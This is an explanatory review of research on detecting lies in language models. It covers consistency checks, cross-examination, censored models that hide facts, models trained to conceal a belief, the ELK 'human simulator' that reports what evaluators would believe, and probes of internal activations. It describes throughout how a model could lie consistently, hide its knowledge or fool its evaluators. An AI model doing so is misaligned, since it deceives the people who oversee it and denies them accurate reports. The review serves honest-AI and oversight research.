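Fluri and colleagues suggest that consistency checks could detect lies, because they assume it is easier to be consistent when telling the truth. In an online summary of their work, they add that contradictions should become better evidence of lying over time. They were almost certain that GPT-4 contradicted itself because of poor reasoning and a poor understanding of the world, not because of hidden goals. They expect such honest contradictions to become rare as models improve, so that a larger share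 of the remaining ones will come from lies.

Suppose a model lies about 100 of 10,000 topics, and questioning exposes a contradiction on half of those 100. If the model also contradicts itself by mistake on 10% of the other topics, lies cause 50 contradictions and mistakes cause 990, so only about 5% of contradictions come from lies. If mistakes cause contradictions on just 0.1% of the other topics, they add only about 10, and about 83% of contradictions come from lies.

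But a more capable model may also be better at keeping its lies consistent. If questioning exposes only one of the 100 lies, the share falls back to about 9%. The argument works only if honest contradictions disappear faster than dishonest ones, and Fluri and colleagues measured neither.

Consistency checks can plausibly expose dishonest answers because lying consistently is harder than telling the truth. For each new question, a lying model has to work out what its false story implies instead of answering from what it believes. Lying should be harder still if the evaluator questions separate copies of the model that can't see each other's answers. Truthful copies will tend to agree because they share the same beliefs, but lying copies have to invent the same details independently. However, identical copies might still invent the same details because they are the same model.

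### Cross-examination

In *LM vs LM* (Cohen, Hamri and colleagues, 2023), one language model cross-examines another. The examiner receives a claim, such as "The Greek god of marriage is Hera", and writes questions about it for the other model. It can then write follow-up questions based on the answers, for up to five turns, before it labels the claim correct or incorrect. In this example, the other model named Hymenaeus when asked directly who the god of marriage was, and the examiner rejected the claim.

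In one experiment, GPT-3.5-turbo played both roles, examined each claim three times and went with the majority verdict. Across four sets of factual questions, it caught 76% to 84% of the false claims, and 82% to 87% of the claims it rejected were false. Asking the model whether it was sure caught only 18% to 36%. When GPT-3 played both roles, removing follow-up questions reduced the share of false claims it caught by 6 to 7 percentage points.

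Most of these false claims were honest mistakes. Cohen and colleagues also told the models to give false answers on purpose, and GPT-3.5-turbo rejected 87% to 99% of those by majority verdict. But this set contained no true claims, so an examiner that rejected everything would have scored 100%. For the cross-examination, they also told the model only that it should answer questions about its claim, which gave it little reason to defend a falsehood.

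Explanations can also be dishonest. *Cross-Examiner* (2025) describes a system that reads a model's explanation of its answer, writes yes-or-no questions about it, and works out which replies would fit the explanation. A reply that doesn't fit shows an inconsistency, but again doesn't show what caused it.

*Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) treats one kind of contradiction as a measure of deception. A model answers a complex question about a chain with a missing link, then a simpler question that depends on the same link. If the model overlooks the gap in the first answer but recognises it in the second, the paper counts this as deception. However, a model that lost track of the longer chain could give the same two answers. The paper also takes a model's general tendency to complete or break chains as a sign of intent, but a bias in its reasoning could also produce this tendency.

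### Models that hide what they know

A better test needs a model that gives false answers despite having the correct information. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) uses Chinese models their developers trained to censor political topics. For example, Qwen3 models often make false statements about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests but occasionally answer correctly, so they have the information.

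Asking a censored model the same question repeatedly can therefore produce contradictions, but this is a slow way to reach the truth. One small Qwen3 model revealed only 26% of the relevant facts over ten answers to each question. The results also don't show how often censored models contradict themselves in general, because the researchers preferred questions that drew a mixture of true and false answers.

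Comparing the models' answers with their judgments of those answers was more informative. The researchers showed the models their own answers as if another model had written them, and asked whether the answers were accurate. The censored models judged this nearly as well as an uncensored model did. A model that rejects its own earlier answer has contradicted itself, and here the contradiction came from knowledge the model was suppressing.

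Cooney and colleagues found a similar split in models they had trained to hide a belief. One model believed the user was a woman. It chose the feminine form of the verb when the user asked it to translate a sentence about going to the bakery into French, but said it had no information when asked whether it thought the user was male or female. The researchers also tested two versions of the experiment's base model on new tasks where the user's gender mattered. The newer version relied on its learned belief in its answer or written reasoning 78% of the time, and the older version did so 60% of the time.

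Comparing the translation with the denial would catch this model. But the evaluator has to guess what belief the model might be hiding before choosing a task that depends on it. Cooney and colleagues didn't measure how many lies such comparisons would expose.

They did test a method from *How to Catch an AI Liar* (Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues, 2023) that avoids the guesswork. After a suspected lie, the evaluator asks a fixed list of unrelated yes-or-no questions, and a classifier checks the answers for a pattern typical of lying. The method isn't a consistency check, because it has no rule that true answers must satisfy, but it also relies on lies affecting later answers. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on lies and on honest answers, was 0.85 when models lied because their instructions told them to. On models trained to lie, it was 0.50, no better than guessing.

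### The diamond in the vault

Some dishonest models might never contradict themselves. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI considers many complicated plans, predicts what the vault's camera would show after each one, and carries out a plan whose video looks good to people. Some plans protect the diamond, but others let a thief take it and leave the camera showing a diamond. To predict that video correctly, the AI must in some sense know about the tampering.

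To ask the AI what happened, the developers add a component called a reporter, which answers questions using the AI's internal state. They train it on cases simple enough for people to know what happened. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. A direct translator reports the information in the AI's internal state. A human simulator predicts and reports what a person would believe after seeing the plan and the video.

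In the training cases, people are right about what happened, so both reporters give the same answers. They differ after a theft that no person could detect:

| Question | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Is the diamond in the vault? | No | Yes |
| Has anyone tampered with the camera? | Yes | No |
| Does the video show what is really happening? | No | Yes |

Both sets of answers are consistent. The human simulator doesn't have to invent a story and keep track of it, because it takes every answer from what a sincere observer would believe. Separate copies would agree for the same reason. Human beliefs aren't perfectly consistent, so the simulator's answers won't be either, but a contradiction in human beliefs about the vault wouldn't necessarily reveal the theft.

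### Comparing answers across situations

Christiano and colleagues considered penalising reporters for inconsistencies between situations. Suppose two plans are nearly identical, but people can see the tampering in only one of the videos. A reporter that mentions tampering only for that video may be reporting what people would notice.

They also give a statistical example in which a feature of a plan looks harmless to people but makes tampering likely. When the feature is present, the AI assigns a 49% probability to tampering and 1% to a successful defence of the diamond, so the diamond will look safe about half the time. People don't understand the feature and assign 1% to each outcome. If they see a diamond that looks safe, they will therefore consider both explanations equally likely.

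Over many such cases, a human simulator reports about a 25% chance of tampering and a 25% chance that the diamond is safe. It almost never reports both together, since either one is enough to explain the video. If the two were independent, they would occur together about 6% of the time. The direct translator gives 49% for tampering, 1% for a safe diamond and about 0.5% for both, as independence implies. The strong negative correlation in the human simulator's answers could therefore expose it.

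Christiano and colleagues still found this insufficient. Training against such checks rewards a reporter for looking consistent to people, and they suspect that some false account could always look consistent, since otherwise consistency alone would be enough to determine the truth. They also argue that a false account might take less computation than an honest one. The computation needed to look consistent depends mostly on how people understand the world, while the computation needed to translate the AI's own model of the world into human terms can keep growing as that model grows.

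They call this argument "very far from watertight" and think some consistency check might give honest reporting a large advantage. Their standard is also deliberately strict. They reject a proposal if they can describe a coherent case in which it fails, however unlikely, so a rejected proposal might still work in practice.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* (2022) cover 197 further proposals, including one from Sam Marks to penalise reporters whose answers change abruptly when the world changes only slightly. Suppose a thief makes ten attempts to put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, each faster than the last, and the camera misses only the tenth. A human simulator reports nine thefts and then a safe diamond, while a direct translator gives much the same answer every time.

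Deciding which situations are similar is difficult. The obvious method, comparing the AI's internal states, can fail if those states resemble sentences, because adding the word "not" changes a state only slightly but changes its meaning completely. Even an honest reporter's answers would then change abruptly between similar states.

### What the 2026 proof adds

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) states part of this argument mathematically. It defines an evaluation simulator as an agent that gives whatever answer its evaluator, whether a person or an automated process, would believe.

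Their first theorem concerns evaluators who make mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict. Copying those mistakes earns more reward than honesty, so every agent that performs as well as possible is an evaluation simulator. The second concerns evaluators who make no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations. If the training method does not favor any of the agents that perform equally well, it may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

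The second theorem shows only that training can't guarantee honesty, and it depends on the two agents performing equally well. With a consistency check that honest agents pass and evaluation simulators fail, the two would no longer perform equally well. Friedl and colleagues don't rule out such a check, and neither do Christiano and colleagues. Both works are theoretical, and neither includes an estimate of how often real training would produce a simulator.

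### Looking inside the model

If two models give the same answers, an evaluator can tell them apart only by examining how they produce them. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger has argued that detecting a deceptive model from its behaviour is probably harder than avoiding one. On this view, research on models' internals should take some priority over behavioural tests. Fluri and colleagues partly agree and say they would switch to examining internals if that worked better. They use consistency checks because these work now, and they think the two approaches can support each other. For example, they used a legal model's internal weights to choose which fact to reword.

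Consistency checks can now find mistakes, but there is only weak evidence that either they or probes of models' internal activations can find lies. Cooney and colleagues tested two such probes, one that reads the activations while the model gives its original answer and one that reads them while it answers the question "did you lie?". On models trained to lie, the first probe's balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.52 and the second's from 0.81 to 0.65.

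The best detector, which scored 0.82, was a language model that read the reasoning the trained models had written before answering, so it could detect contradictions between a model's reasoning and its answer. But the researchers had discarded responses whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the hidden belief, which made detection easier.

Cooney and colleagues compared four lie detectors on 31 models, with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, that were instructed to lie. All four detectors did better on more capable models. This fits the hope that lies will become easier to detect as models improve, but they didn't repeat the comparison with models trained to lie.

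*Telling FIBS* (2026) is more optimistic about probes, and reports that they effectively detect sabotage as well as deception that a model doesn't put into words. Its data combine honest and deceptive exchanges with honest and deceptive answers to follow-up questions, including cases in which a model lies and then corrects itself.

All such experiments share a problem that Cooney and colleagues describe as circular. To know that a test model is lying, researchers need some way to find out what it believes, so they can't use a model that hides its beliefs in every setting. Cooney and colleagues conclude that lie detectors may be useful alongside other auditing tools but can't yet support confident claims about what a model believes.
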